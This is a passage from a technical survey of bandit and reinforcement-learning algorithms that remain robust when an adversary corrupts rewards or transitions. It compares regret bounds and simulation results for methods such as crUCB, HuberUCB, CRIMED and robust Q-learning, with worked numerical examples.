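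Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, allow genuine rewards to be heavy-tailed. If the noise has a finite variance, the rate is still d√T + dC. If only its moment of order 1.5 is finite, the bound becomes

dT^(2/3) + dT^(1/6)·C.

The corruption term now grows with the length of the run, by a factor that reaches 10 at a million rounds. The influence of false rewards is harder to limit when genuine rewards can also be extreme. The regret per round still goes to zero if C grows more slowly than T^(5/6).

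Di and Gu consider adversarial linear bandits, where rewards have no fixed means. The weights can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the learner's regret is measured against the best fixed action. False observations are a separate kind of tampering from changing rewards. The adversary picks the false value after seeing the action, so the values it would report for different actions need not fit any single set of weights, and the regret still depends on the true rewards.

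Dividing by the probability of the chosen action, as Tsallis-INF does, would magnify corruption of rarely chosen actions. Di and Gu instead use an estimate that limits how much a false reward can change it, with a separate limit for each action. For K actions and a known budget, they prove regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. For general action sets, the bound is d√T + dC, the same as for fixed weights, but the method is then too slow to run in practice. The previous best bound, by Liu and colleagues, had √(d³T) as its first term, which is ten times as large as d√T when d = 100.

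## Online regret when a constant fraction is corrupted

Under Huber contamination with ε = 0.01, about 10,000 rewards in a million rounds are false. Over the same number of rounds, an adversary with a corruption budget of 10,000 can force a regret of 5,000 for any gap from 0.01 to 1. Regret can often be far lower under random contamination, because the false rewards arrive at a steady, low rate.

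### Gaps larger and smaller than the bias

Suppose that contamination shifts the learner's estimate of each arm by at most b, and that random error adds at most r = √(2 log T / n) after n pulls. The learner always plays the arm with the highest estimate plus r, as UCB1 does. For a bad arm with true mean μ, that sum is at most μ + b + 2r. For the best arm, with true mean μ\*, it is at least μ\* − b, because adding r makes up for the random error. So the learner plays the bad arm only while

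2r ≥ Δ − 2b.

If the gap Δ is greater than 2b, this stops being true after about 8 log T/(Δ − 2b)² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes a total of order

Δ log T/(Δ − 2b)².

If Δ is at most 2b, the condition may hold forever, and the learner may then play the bad arm in every round and incur regret of up to 2bT.

When the number of rounds is limited, a learner may keep playing a bad arm even if its gap is slightly above 2b. With b = 0.01 and a gap of 0.021, the bound allows 110 million pulls of the bad arm, so a learner with only a million rounds may play it throughout and incur regret of 21,000.

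In the example with true means of 0.6 and 0.5, the Huber adversary moves the recorded means to 0.594 and 0.505. The two biases total 0.011, which replaces 2b and reduces the gap from 0.1 to 0.089. Over a million rounds, the learner pulls the worse arm on the order of log T/0.089² times, and each pull loses the true gap of 0.1. The regret is therefore about 174 before constants, compared with 138 without contamination, so the 10,000 false rewards raise it by about a quarter.

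The learner does not need to know b, which appears only in the analysis. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each is corrupted independently with probability ε, the expected value of an ordinary average shifts by at most ε, so b is at most ε. UCB1 therefore keeps logarithmic regret under Huber contamination whenever the gap exceeds 2ε, even though an adversary that chooses which rounds to corrupt can make it fail with a budget of order log T.

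### Why the lower bound for a total does not apply

The budget adversary can force a regret of 5,000 at a gap of 0.1 by using 0.1 of its budget per round to hide the gap for 100,000 rounds. The Huber adversary would need to falsify rewards in one round out of 11 to hide the same gap, but it can do so in only one out of 100. Over a million rounds its total corruption is about the same, but it cannot concentrate that corruption in the early rounds.

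The adversary can force linear regret when the gap between the two arms is small enough. At ε = 0.01, it can hide a gap of ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.0101, for the whole run. The learner then behaves the same way whichever arm is better, so over a million rounds its regrets in the two cases add up to about 10,100, and in one of them it loses at least 5,050.

The worst-case loss is therefore at least about εT/2 under either limit. A budget adversary can cause a loss this large at any gap between 0.01 and 1, but a Huber adversary can do so only when the arms are nearly equal.

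The two-regime argument also gives a worst-case upper bound on regret. Arms with gaps of at most 4b together add at most 4bT to the regret. For any larger gap, Δ − 2b is more than Δ/2, so contamination increases the bound on the number of pulls by at most a factor of four. The total regret for K arms is therefore at most of order √(KT log T) + bT.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Private and Robust Bandits*, prove a lower bound of this form for heavy-tailed rewards. They assume that the average of |reward|^k is at most 1 for some k of at least 2. Leaving aside the cost of the privacy protection that they also require, some problem then forces a regret of order

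√(KT) + ε^(1 − 1/k)·T.

With ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the second term is 100,000 for k = 2 and about 32,000 for k = 4. It approaches 10,000 as k grows and extreme rewards become rarer.

An elimination algorithm by Wu and colleagues comes within logarithmic factors of this bound in long runs. Before averaging, it sets to zero every reward whose absolute value exceeds M. Zeroing genuine rewards causes an error of up to 1/M^(k−1), and the false rewards that remain add at most about εM. These two errors are equal when M = ε^(−1/k), where each is ε^(1 − 1/k). For k = 2 and ε = 0.01, M is 10 and the error is of order 0.1.

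### crUCB

crUCB, the algorithm of Niss and Tewari, puts a trimmed mean or a shorth mean in place of UCB1's ordinary average. It needs an upper bound α on the share of false rewards and a bound on the scale σ of the genuine ones. Its guarantee assumes their cap of ε on each arm's false share at every moment.

With the trimmed mean, regret is at most 8σ√(KT log T), plus a constant for each arm, as long as

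ε ≤ α ≤ Δ/(4(Δ + 4σ√(6 log T))),

where Δ is the smallest gap. This is the same order as UCB1's worst-case regret on clean data. The condition keeps the bias in their error bound below a quarter of the smallest gap, so every bad arm is in the logarithmic regime. It is strict: at ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the smallest gap has to be about 1.5σ. For larger contamination, Niss and Tewari give a bound of order σ√(KT) + ασT/(1 − 4α), up to logarithmic factors, for any α between ε and 1/4.

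Their simulations use contamination levels of 5% and 10%, although the condition allows only about 0.6% for the rewards involved. The simulations imitate ratings by students, with five arms, 1,000 rounds and rewards from 0 to 10. The best arm averages 9 and the others 8. In each round, the adversary has a 5% or 10% chance of replacing the reward with one that favours the worse arms.

The comparison includes UCB1, Tsallis-INF, EXP3 (a standard algorithm for fully adversarial rewards) and EXP3++ (a variant for both genuine and adversarial rewards). On clean data, the last three did poorly compared with the upper-confidence-bound algorithms. Tsallis-INF was the best of the three, but its regret rose with contamination, while crUCB's changed only slightly. These results are averages over only ten trials, and the short run favours crUCB because Tsallis-INF's guarantee concerns how regret grows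 over a long one.

Setting α too high, or slightly too low, made little difference. The choice of σ mattered more, and setting it below its true value often improved performance because the algorithm explored less.

In another test, the adversary placed its false rewards at the start of the run, which breaks the cap. Every algorithm did badly, although Tsallis-INF and EXP3++ recovered somewhat. Niss and Tewari left out BARBAR, which has a guarantee against such attacks, because its first epoch would have lasted longer than the whole run. They describe early attacks in short runs as an open problem.

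### A single disastrous reward

Replacing the average with a robust estimator is not always enough. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) describes how an upper-confidence-bound algorithm that uses the median can fail. If the first reward from the best arm is false and hugely negative, so is the median, and the algorithm never tries the arm again to collect the genuine rewards that would correct the median.

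With ε = 0.01, this happens in at least one run in a hundred. If the gap is 0.1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, such a run has regret of about 100,000, which adds about 1,000 to the expected regret. Both figures grow in proportion to T.

The remedy is to force the learner to keep pulling every arm. The probability that half of an arm's rewards are corrupted falls exponentially with the number of pulls, so on the order of log T pulls make it negligible. Guan and colleagues' algorithm, med-E-UCB, divides the run into blocks and starts each block by pulling every arm a few times, so by round t it has pulled each arm on the order of log t times. If the arms' medians are far enough apart, the regret then stays of order log T, however large the corrupted rewards are. A second algorithm needs no extra pulls because it already plays a random arm in a small share of rounds.

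The constant can be very large. For normal rewards with a gap of 0.1σ and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires at least 280,000 compulsory pulls of each arm in a million rounds.

crUCB has no compulsory trials after the first pull of each arm. The cap in its model does the same job, because at ε = 0.01 the first 99 rewards from every arm are genuine.

### HuberUCB

Basu and colleagues assume only that genuine rewards have finite variance, and corrupted ones can take any value. Their algorithm, HuberUCB, adds an allowance for random error and contamination to Huber's estimate of each arm's mean. It also forces some pulls of every arm, but far fewer than med-E-UCB does. For normal rewards with ε = 0.01, it forces about 69 pulls of each arm in a million rounds.

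They prove lower bounds for algorithms that perform well on every problem in a given class. For arms that pay 0 or 1, the number of pulls of a bad arm depends on what they call the corrupted gap,

Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ.

Let g be the part of the gap between two arms' mean rewards that the adversary cannot hide. When g is small but positive, the learner needs at least order σ² log T / g² pulls to tell the arms apart. No number of pulls is enough if the gap is so small that the adversary can make the two arms look identical.

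Contamination also limits how much a large gap can help. If one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, a single clean pull of each would settle the matter. With contamination, any one reward might be false, and the number of pulls is at least

log T/((1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)).

At ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the bound is about three pulls. It depends only on ε and T, so a wider gap cannot reduce it.

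HuberUCB's regret is of order log T, but its guarantee starts at a much larger gap than the lower bound suggests. For symmetric rewards, the analysis replaces the corrupted gap with Δ(p − ε) − 32εσ, where p is the probability that a genuine reward lies within 2σ of its mean. With normal rewards, a gap of σ and ε = 0.01, the resulting bound allows about 620 log T pulls of a bad arm, compared with about 2 log T needed without corruption. Skewed rewards need a still larger gap, because Huber's estimator does not converge to their mean. For them, even with the best threshold, the guarantee at ε = 0.01 begins at a gap of about 1.2σ.

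In the experiments, HuberUCB's regret grew logarithmically after the compulsory trials. Under contamination, regret grew linearly for EXP3 and for two algorithms designed for uncontaminated heavy-tailed rewards. In one problem, three arms gave rewards of 0 or 1, with true means of 0.1, 0.97 and 0.99. At ε = 0.05, false rewards lowered the best arm's recorded mean to 0.941 and raised the second arm's to 0.971.

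The theory does not explain this success. At that rate, an adversary can hide any gap up to 0.053, and the gap between the top two arms was 0.02. Basu and colleagues also set the estimator's threshold at 0.1σ, although their theorem requires at least 4σ. Using each arm's own σ may have helped, because σ contains a good deal of information about the mean when rewards are 0 or 1. In their other problems, the false rewards were around 100 or −1,000, while genuine means were at most 1. Such outliers are easier for a robust estimator to handle than plausible false values.

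The algorithm recomputes its estimate from all past rewards in every round, so its running time grows with the square of T. A faster version, SeqHuberUCB, does the full computation only when the number of rewards reaches a power of two, and makes a small correction in between. Its running time is proportional to T, but its regret bound is three to four times as large.

### CRIMED

For normal rewards with a known variance, *CRIMED* determines the best possible constant in front of log T in the regret. The lower bound comes from the evidence the learner needs before it can stop playing a bad arm, since it must first rule out that the arm is as good as the best one. This evidence accumulates at a rate that depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of observed rewards in the two cases. The adversary chooses the false rewards in both cases to minimize this divergence,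 so the number of times the learner must play the bad arm is at least log T divided by the minimum divergence.

For a gap of 0.2σ and ε = 0.01, the divergence is 0.02 on clean data and about 0.0128 under the worst contamination, so the number of pulls rises from 50 log T to about 78 log T.

The adversary does the most harm by adding moderately high false rewards to the bad arm and moderately low ones to the best arm. These fall in the tails, where genuine rewards would give the clearest evidence of which arm is better. An outlier, such as a reward of a billion, would do less damage because the learner would identify it as false.

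The divergence falls to zero when the gap is at most

2σ·Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. This is the exact boundary for normal rewards. Below it no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret, and above it the CRIMED algorithm does.

CRIMED estimates each arm by the median of its rewards. It then increases the difference between medians by the most that the adversary could have shrunk it. For each arm, it multiplies the resulting divergence from the leading arm by the arm's number of pulls, then adds the logarithm of that number of pulls. It plays the arm with the lowest total, which is one that the learner has tried rarely or has little evidence against.

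As T goes to infinity, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound exactly for any ε below 1/2, whereas HuberUCB's guarantee requires ε below 1/5. Convergence to the lower bound is extremely slow because an error term in the proof shrinks only with log log log T. At a million rounds, the explicit bound is vacuous for a gap of 0.2σ.

The experiments are more informative about runs of practical length. They use three arms with normally distributed rewards, with means 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and set ε = 0.01 over 10,000 rounds. In one setting, the false rewards are around 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best, which gives the second arm the highest recorded mean. CRIMED without its protection against corruption had linear regret in that setting. The full algorithm's regret was logarithmic and lower than that of the earlier algorithm by Basu and colleagues.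 A version of CRIMED with only one compulsory pull per arm had even lower regret.

The table shows how large the smallest gap must be for each guarantee to apply, with normal rewards, ε = 0.01 and a million rounds.

| Algorithm | Limit on contamination | Estimator | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| crUCB | Share of at most ε for each arm at every moment | Trimmed mean | 1.5σ |
| HuberUCB | Huber contamination | Huber's estimator | 0.34σ |
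| med-E-UCB | Attack with probability ε in each round | Median | 0.050σ |
| CRIMED | Huber contamination | Median | 0.025σ |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from the proofs. The boundary for med-E-UCB is twice that for CRIMED because the med-E-UCB analysis also covers an adversary that chooses which of an arm's rewards to falsify.

The CRIMED algorithm has to know ε. *CRIMED* proves that no method can construct a valid confidence interval for a contaminated arm's mean without an upper bound on ε. Basu and colleagues note that estimating ε from the data is also hard. The usual methods count points far from the bulk of the data, but false rewards can lie anywhere. BARBAR and Tsallis-INF need no information about the corruption budget, though they rely on bounded rewards. UCB1 likewise needs no information about ε under Huber contamination when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

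### When the options change from round to round

In a linear bandit whose actions change from round to round, there is no fixed gap between arms. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem under Huber contamination. An adversary may also choose the actions' features in each round, based on everything that has happened so far.

For K actions and random noise of scale σ, their algorithm has a clean regret of order

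σε√(K log(1/ε))·T,

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. With two actions, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the linear term is about 3,000 per million rounds before constants. The bound contains no gap that could make this term disappear, because the adversary can keep offering actions that are nearly equal.

The linear term does not depend on R, the range of the expected rewards. This matters when rewards vary widely between actions but each action's reward is predictable, as with a robotic arm where some movements require far more torque than others. The algorithm alternates between fitting the weights by least squares and reducing the influence of suspicious observations. Chen and colleagues prove that on some problems, any simpler method that only minimises a convex loss, including Huber's, has a squared prediction error of at least order ε³Rσ, which grows with R.

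The guarantee depends on random coin flips choosing which rounds are corrupted. Suppose that a single feature is 0 in 99% of rounds and 1 in the rest, and its weight is either R or −R. The learner can infer the sign only from rounds where the feature is 1. If an adversary can choose which 1% of rounds to corrupt, it can falsify the responses in all of those, and the sign stays unknown. The learner's average squared error is then at least of order εR², or about 100 for R = 100 and ε = 0.01. The same happens if coin flips choose the rounds but the adversary can also falsify the features, because it can invent misleading rounds where the feature is 1.

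The share of false rewards must therefore be low among the observations that reveal the answer, not just overall. Niss and Tewari ensure this for ordinary bandits by capping the share for each arm separately.

### Is regret the right goal?

Altschuler and colleagues study best-arm identification and argue that minimising cumulative regret is "not a reasonable goal" in their model, because false rewards can be arbitrary and unbounded. The objection is sound for regret computed from observed rewards. The contaminated rewards may not have a mean, and one false reward of a billion makes the learner's observed total enormous even if it played the worst arm throughout.

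Niss and Tewari argue that regret should count only the true rewards of the arms played, a measure known as clean regret. They reject any measure that compares true rewards with observed ones, because it can be negative and it is unclear what value even a perfect strategy should achieve. Basu et al., Wu et al. and Chen et al. also use clean regret. Under this measure, false rewards, however large, affect regret only by misleading the learner.

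This answers the objection when contamination is an error in the record. If a bee-keeper miscounts dead mites, the error doesn't change how many the treatment killed, so clean regret measures what the bee-keeper cares about. Clean regret fits less well when the extreme value is real. Basu and colleagues also mention hail and pest outbreaks, which can destroy part of a crop. The farmer loses that harvest, but clean regret leaves the loss out. If some crops withstand hail better than others, a learner with low clean regret may choose the wrong one.

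Clean regret also requires the true rewards to have means, which Altschuler and colleagues do not assume. Adding up differences between medians would avoid this requirement, but the sum would not measure the reward lost. Outside a simulation, a learner cannot calculate its clean regret because it never sees the true means. A company that uses one of these algorithms therefore has to rely on the theorem and its own estimate of ε.

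## Online reinforcement learning under each limit

In a bandit, a false reward corrupts one record, and the next round starts afresh. In a Markov decision process, the adversary may also change the next state, which affects the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the right first action leads to a room where every later step gives a reward of 1. If the adversary sends the learner to a room with no rewards instead, one altered transition removes nine units of reward. The nine later records are genuine, but they describe the room with no rewards, and the learner may conclude that the right first action leads there.

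### Why false transitions are harder than false rewards

An adversary that controls only the rewards does limited harm. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) notes that existing algorithms keep regret of order √T over T episodes even if the adversary picks new rewards every episode, as long as the transitions stay fixed. Regret here compares the learner with the best single policy on the rewards that actually occurred.

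Those algorithms rely on a fixed policy visiting each state with the same probability in every episode. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, point out that an adversary can break this assumption by altering a single step. The same policy is then likely to reach a state in some episodes and unlikely to reach it in others, so its past results are of little use for predicting its next one.

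If the adversary controls every transition and the learner sees only the outcomes of its own actions, regret must grow exponentially with the horizon H. For S states, A actions and T episodes, Schlisselberg and colleagues cite a best possible rate of √((SA)^H·T), up to logarithmic factors, when regret is measured against policies that may use the whole history of an episode. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, this exceeds the largest possible regret until T reaches about 100 billion.

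Work on corruption budgets assumes that one fixed process generates the data and limits how far the adversary departs from it. Wei and colleagues consider episodes of H steps and scale rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. For each state and action, they add the expected immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. They then calculate the most that the adversary's changes could shift this sum if states could have any values between 0 and 1. The corruption in an episode is H times the largest shift for any state and action, because the same change could do harm at every step.

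In a ten-step episode, shifting a probability of 0.1 from one next state to another counts as one unit of corruption. The count is the same whether the adversary does this at one state or at all of them, and whether or not the learner visits those states. An episode of H steps can use at most 2H units.

### A budget of corrupted episodes

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for false transitions. They use a count budget, in which C is the number of corrupted episodes. Before each episode, the adversary sees the learner's action probabilities and can replace all rewards and transitions for that episode. The learner does not know C.

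Neither of the usual approaches to exploration works here. Elimination samples evenly from the surviving actions, which is far too slow when reward depends on a sequence of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, sampling evenly produces any given sequence about once in a million episodes. Optimistic algorithms, which extend upper confidence bounds to whole policies, find good sequences quickly, but false data can mislead them as it misleads UCB1.

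The solution extends the multi-layer race for bandits, in which the slow layers receive so little of the data that they encounter little corruption. In a bandit, a slow layer's estimates can easily be used to check a fast layer's because both layers choose from the same arms. In a Markov decision process, corruption may lead a fast layer to spend its time in states that the slow layer never visits. The algorithm therefore starts each episode with the fastest layer and, at each step, switches to a slower one with a small probability. The slower layer then continues from states that the fast layer has reached and estimates their values.

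Each layer also computes a second estimate from all the data, with a wider margin for corruption, and uses whichever upper bound is tighter. It passes down a list of the actions that might still be best, and the next faster layer chooses only from that list. The regret is of order

(C + 1) × (√(SAT) + SA(C + S)),

apart from logarithms and powers of H. When the gaps between actions are large, a quantity that grows only logarithmically with T can replace √(SAT).

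Because C multiplies √T, the bound is vacuous once C exceeds about √T. That limit is about 1,000 corrupted episodes in a million, or 0.1%, and about 0.003% of episodes in a billion. For linear Markov decision processes, the limit falls to order T^(1/4), or about 32 episodes in a million.

Lykouris and colleagues also give a simpler method for tabular problems, which allows for √(T/(SA)) corrupted episodes from the start. With ten states (S), five actions (A) and a million episodes (T), that is about 141 corrupted episodes. This allowance does not change the order of the worst-case regret, but the learner loses the better rate for large gaps.

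The paper defines regret by comparing the learner with the best policy for each episode as the adversary has altered it. This adds at most CH to clean regret. Some loss of that order is unavoidable because, if every state is a separate bandit, the adversary can set all rewards to 0 except that of the action the learner is least likely to choose.

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a regret bound of √T + C², where C is the total reward and transition corruption. This keeps corruption separate from the √T term. The paper's exploration method estimates the value of every policy in a given set to within ε₀ + Cε₀², where ε₀ is the target accuracy. Reaching accuracy ε₀ takes on the order of 1/ε₀² episodes, so corruption dominates the error for about the first C² episodes, which is consistent with the C² term in the regret bound. The method is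 too slow to run in practice.

### Testing guesses about C

Wei and colleagues reduce the regret to order √T + C in tabular reinforcement learning, without knowing C. This matches the dependence on T and C in a known lower bound. They start from algorithms that work well when given an upper bound on C, and run several copies with guesses for that bound, each twice the previous one.

A random draw decides which copy of the algorithm controls each episode. The copy with the smallest guess of the total corruption controls about half the episodes or more, and each doubling of the guess halves the chance of control. A copy whose guess is twice as large is therefore exposed to half as large a share of the actual corruption, so every copy needs about the same allowance for corruption and incurs about the same extra regret.

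The algorithm then compares the copies' rewards, adjusted for how often each copy acts. If the copy with the smallest guess earns clearly less than a more cautious copy, its guess must have been too low, so the algorithm drops it and restarts with the next guess. The cautious copy does not have to identify which action the other copy got wrong, which is the slow step in the layered method.

The first guess is about √T, because a smaller one would not improve the worst-case rate. In a run of a million episodes with C = 10,000, the guesses start at 1,024, ignoring other factors. With high probability they go no higher than 16,384, because a guess above the true total passes the test.

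A refined version has regret of order min(1/Δ, √T) + C, where Δ is the gap in value between the best policy and the second best. This gap can be tiny if the two policies differ only in a rarely reached state. For example, if one episode in 1,000 reaches that state and the choice there changes the return by 0.1, then Δ is 0.0001 and 1/Δ is 10,000. Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000, so it gives the better bound.

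The table ignores logarithms and the numbers of states, actions, features and steps. It assumes a million episodes.

| Algorithm | Regret | C = 100 | C = 10,000 | Practical to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, tables | C√T + C² | 110,000 | Vacuous | Yes |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tables | √T + C² | 11,000 | Vacuous | No |
| Wei and colleagues, tables | √T + C | 1,100 | 11,000 | Yes |
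| Wei and colleagues, linear features | √((1 + C)T) | 10,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, linear features | √T + C | 1,100 | 11,000 | No |

None of these algorithms needs to know the total corruption C. The √T + C bound grows linearly with C, as in bandits, but Wei and colleagues' bound multiplies C by SA and by powers of H.

False rewards can add less than false transitions if regret counts the rewards that actually occurred. Jin proves a rate of √T plus the total change to the transitions, however much the rewards change. When the rewards mostly follow a fixed pattern, the rate improves to

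U + √(U·C_L) + C_P,

where C_L and C_P are the corruption of rewards and transitions, and U depends on the gaps and grows only logarithmically with T. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a reward term of the same form for a method that adjusts its policy directly, when the learner sees the losses of all actions after each episode.

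A total is a poor description of a weakness that never goes away. If one router in a network misbehaves in every episode, the total change grows in proportion to T, and so do all these bounds. Schlisselberg and colleagues instead limit where the adversary acts. It controls the transitions at Λ fixed steps of each episode, with no limit on the size or frequency of the changes, and the other transitions never change. If the learner knows which steps these are and they are consecutive, regret is of order

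H√(T(SA)^(Λ+1)).

With ten states, five actions, ten steps and one vulnerable step, the regret bound is about 500,000 over a million episodes, ignoring logarithms and constants. The maximum possible regret is ten million. Regret compares the learner with the best policy under the transitions that occurred, because the learner cannot be expected to match a policy for a network without the faulty router.

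### A constant share of episodes

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the adversary corrupt up to a fraction ε of all episodes. The adversary sees every action, true reward and true next state before deciding what to change, and it can set false rewards to any number. It also chooses which episodes to corrupt, so it can save its corruption for later or use it all at once.

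They use discounted rewards, in which a reward k steps ahead has weight γ^k for some γ below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of the horizon H and equals 100 when γ = 0.99.

For any algorithm, there is a problem on which it fails, with probability at least 1/4, to find a policy within

ε/(2(1 − γ))

of the best. This is of order Hε, and more data does not help. To see where the factor H comes from, suppose the first action leads either to a state that pays 1 forever or to one that pays nothing. By redirecting a fraction ε of the episodes, the adversary can hide a difference of order ε in the chance of reaching the good state. That difference is worth about ε/(1 − γ), because one redirected step decides all the later rewards.

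The upper bound comes from natural policy gradient, a standard method that already has some robustness to corruption. In each iteration, the learner runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, fits a linear model of each action's long-run value, and makes actions with high fitted values more likely. False data can affect the policy only through this fit. If false rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction ε of the batch is corrupt, the mean squared error of the fit rises by at most order ε, so the root-mean-square error rises by at most order √ε.

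An adversary cannot increase this bound by concentrating the same amount of corruption in a few batches. Corrupting 1% of every batch gives an average square root of the per-batch corruption fraction of 0.1, while corrupting all the data in 1% of the batches gives only 0.01. Each batch contains newly collected data, and a cap on the fitted weights limits how far one bad batch can move the policy.

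The returned policy falls short of the best by at most order √(κε), with further factors for the horizon, the number of actions and the size of the weights. The guarantee assumes that the learner can start episodes from a "reset distribution" that spreads them over useful states and actions, for example by using a good exploration policy. The relative condition number κ measures how well this distribution covers what the best policy would see. In the tabular case, κ compares the reset distribution with one that draws states as often as the best policy visits them and picks actions uniformly at random. It is the largest ratio of a state-action pair's probability under the second distribution to its probability under the reset distribution. If the two distributions match, κ is 1. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that the reset distribution picks 1% of the time, κ is at least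 10. With linear features, κ compares how much the data vary in each direction instead of how often each pair occurs.

The algorithm does not need to know ε, but the fraction it can handle may be very small. For a tabular problem with two actions, κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the upper bound is √(2ε/0.1⁵) before constants and logarithms. It falls below 10, the largest possible value, only when ε is below 0.0005. The lower bound at ε = 0.0005 is 0.0025.

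The budget result of Wei and colleagues, from later the same year, also covers a constant contamination fraction ε, since C is then at most 2HεT. It needs no reset distribution, but it requires the adversary to choose its changes before each episode. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, the factors SA and 2H alone make the bound vacuous unless ε is below about 0.001.

If false rewards can take any value, Zhang and colleagues replace the ordinary fit with one that removes suspicious records. It finds the direction in which records differ most in how they would change the fitted weights, discards those with the largest effect in that direction, and fits again. The guarantee weakens to order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for √ε. Without a reset distribution, a version that does its own exploration has a loss of order d²ε^(1/7) for d features, and its settings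 depend on ε. Zhang and colleagues' later paper covers offline learning, where adapting to an unknown ε is generally impossible. In it, they say that no online algorithm is known to reach order Hε without additional information.

The filter did much better in simulations than it is guaranteed to. On six simulated robots, the adversary reversed the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. A standard policy-gradient method failed on all six, while the filtered version did about as well as it did without an attack. In a stronger attack with a factor of 100, the standard method taught a robot to run backwards. On the hardest task, the standard method withstood factors of up to 4, which is consistent with the theory for bounded rewards. These results come from only three random seeds, and the adversary never used subtle false values.

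### Q-learning and temporal-difference learning

Maity and Mitra study Huber contamination of single steps instead of whole episodes. The difference matters for long episodes because, if each step is contaminated with probability 0.01, about 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one contaminated step.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of one fixed policy. Q-learning estimates Q\*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Both use bootstrapping, which means that they update an estimate with the help of other estimates. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning makes the change

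Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state and α sets the size of the update. A lasting error b in the estimated rewards enters the next state's value as well, and the one after that, so it can grow to b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, that is 100b.

*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) assumes that each reward is corrupted with probability ε and that a corrupted reward can be any number. It proves that for any ε above 0, an adversary can make ordinary TD learning converge to any value the adversary chooses. For example, a single state that always gives a reward of 0.5 has a true value of 5 when γ = 0.9. If the adversary replaces one reward in 1,000 with 10,000, the estimate converges to about 105.

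The robust version uses a median of means. It keeps only observations far enough apart in time to be nearly independent, divides them into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of the averages. With ε = 0.01, a bucket holds about eight rewards, and about 92% of buckets contain no false rewards. The average of eight rewards still has a random error of about a third of the rewards' standard deviation, σ. A longer run brings more false rewards, so it needs more buckets rather than bigger ones. Because the buckets stay small, an error of order σ√ε can remain however long the run is. A second safeguard resets any estimate that is implausibly large.

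The mean squared error is of order 1/T + ε, with further factors for the policy and the features, so the error itself has a floor of order √ε. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order

σ√ε/(1 − γ).

The rate is √ε because the paper assumes only that genuine rewards have finite variance. The algorithm has to know ε and how quickly the observations become independent.

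*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extends this to Q-learning, using a trimmed mean of the past rewards for each state-action pair. The largest error in the estimate of Q\* shrinks like 1/√T towards a floor of order √ε/(λ(1 − γ)), where λ is the share of steps spent on the rarest pair. The lower bound has the same form as for TD learning and does not contain λ. If the rarest pair accounts for 1% of the steps, the guaranteed floor is therefore 100 times the lower bound, ignoring constant factors.

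The algorithm requires λ and an upper bound on ε. A second version does not require a bound on the size or spread of genuine rewards. If genuine rewards are deterministic, the floor disappears, because more than half of the observations for each pair eventually equal the true reward, so their median does too.

### False next states

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, July 2026) allows false next states as well as false rewards. Each reward is false with probability ε_R, and each reported next state is false with probability ε_S. The adversary changes only the report, as a faulty sensor would, so the learner still reaches the true next state but may be misled about where it is.

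The new algorithm holds its value table fixed while it collects a batch of data. For each state-action pair, it then computes a robust average of the rewards and another of the next states' estimated values, and updates the whole table once. With a million steps and γ = 0.9, it makes only 277 updates. The error floor is of the order of the larger of

ε_S/(1 − γ)² and √ε_R/(1 − γ),

with factors for the size and spread of the rewards.

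The error from false next states scales with ε rather than √ε because the learner can bound the values in its own table to order 1/(1 − γ). A fraction ε_S of false next states therefore moves the average of these values by at most order ε_S/(1 − γ). Bootstrapping then multiplies this error by another 1/(1 − γ). When both corruption rates are 0.01, the reward and next-state terms are equal at γ = 0.9, but the next-state term is ten times larger at γ = 0.99. The paper shows that the reward term is the best possible, but gives no lower bound for the next-state term.

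Batching also removes the factor 1/λ from the floor, because a Huber adversary cannot aim its false records at the rare pair. The learner still has to wait for enough visits to that pair.

In simulations with 100 states, 40 actions and false rewards of −1,000,000, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the new method settled near Q\* even with 20% corruption. The simulations only mildly test the new part of the theory, because they used γ = 0.5, which makes rewards more than a few steps ahead almost irrelevant, and picked the false next states at random.

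### Why these papers bound the final error

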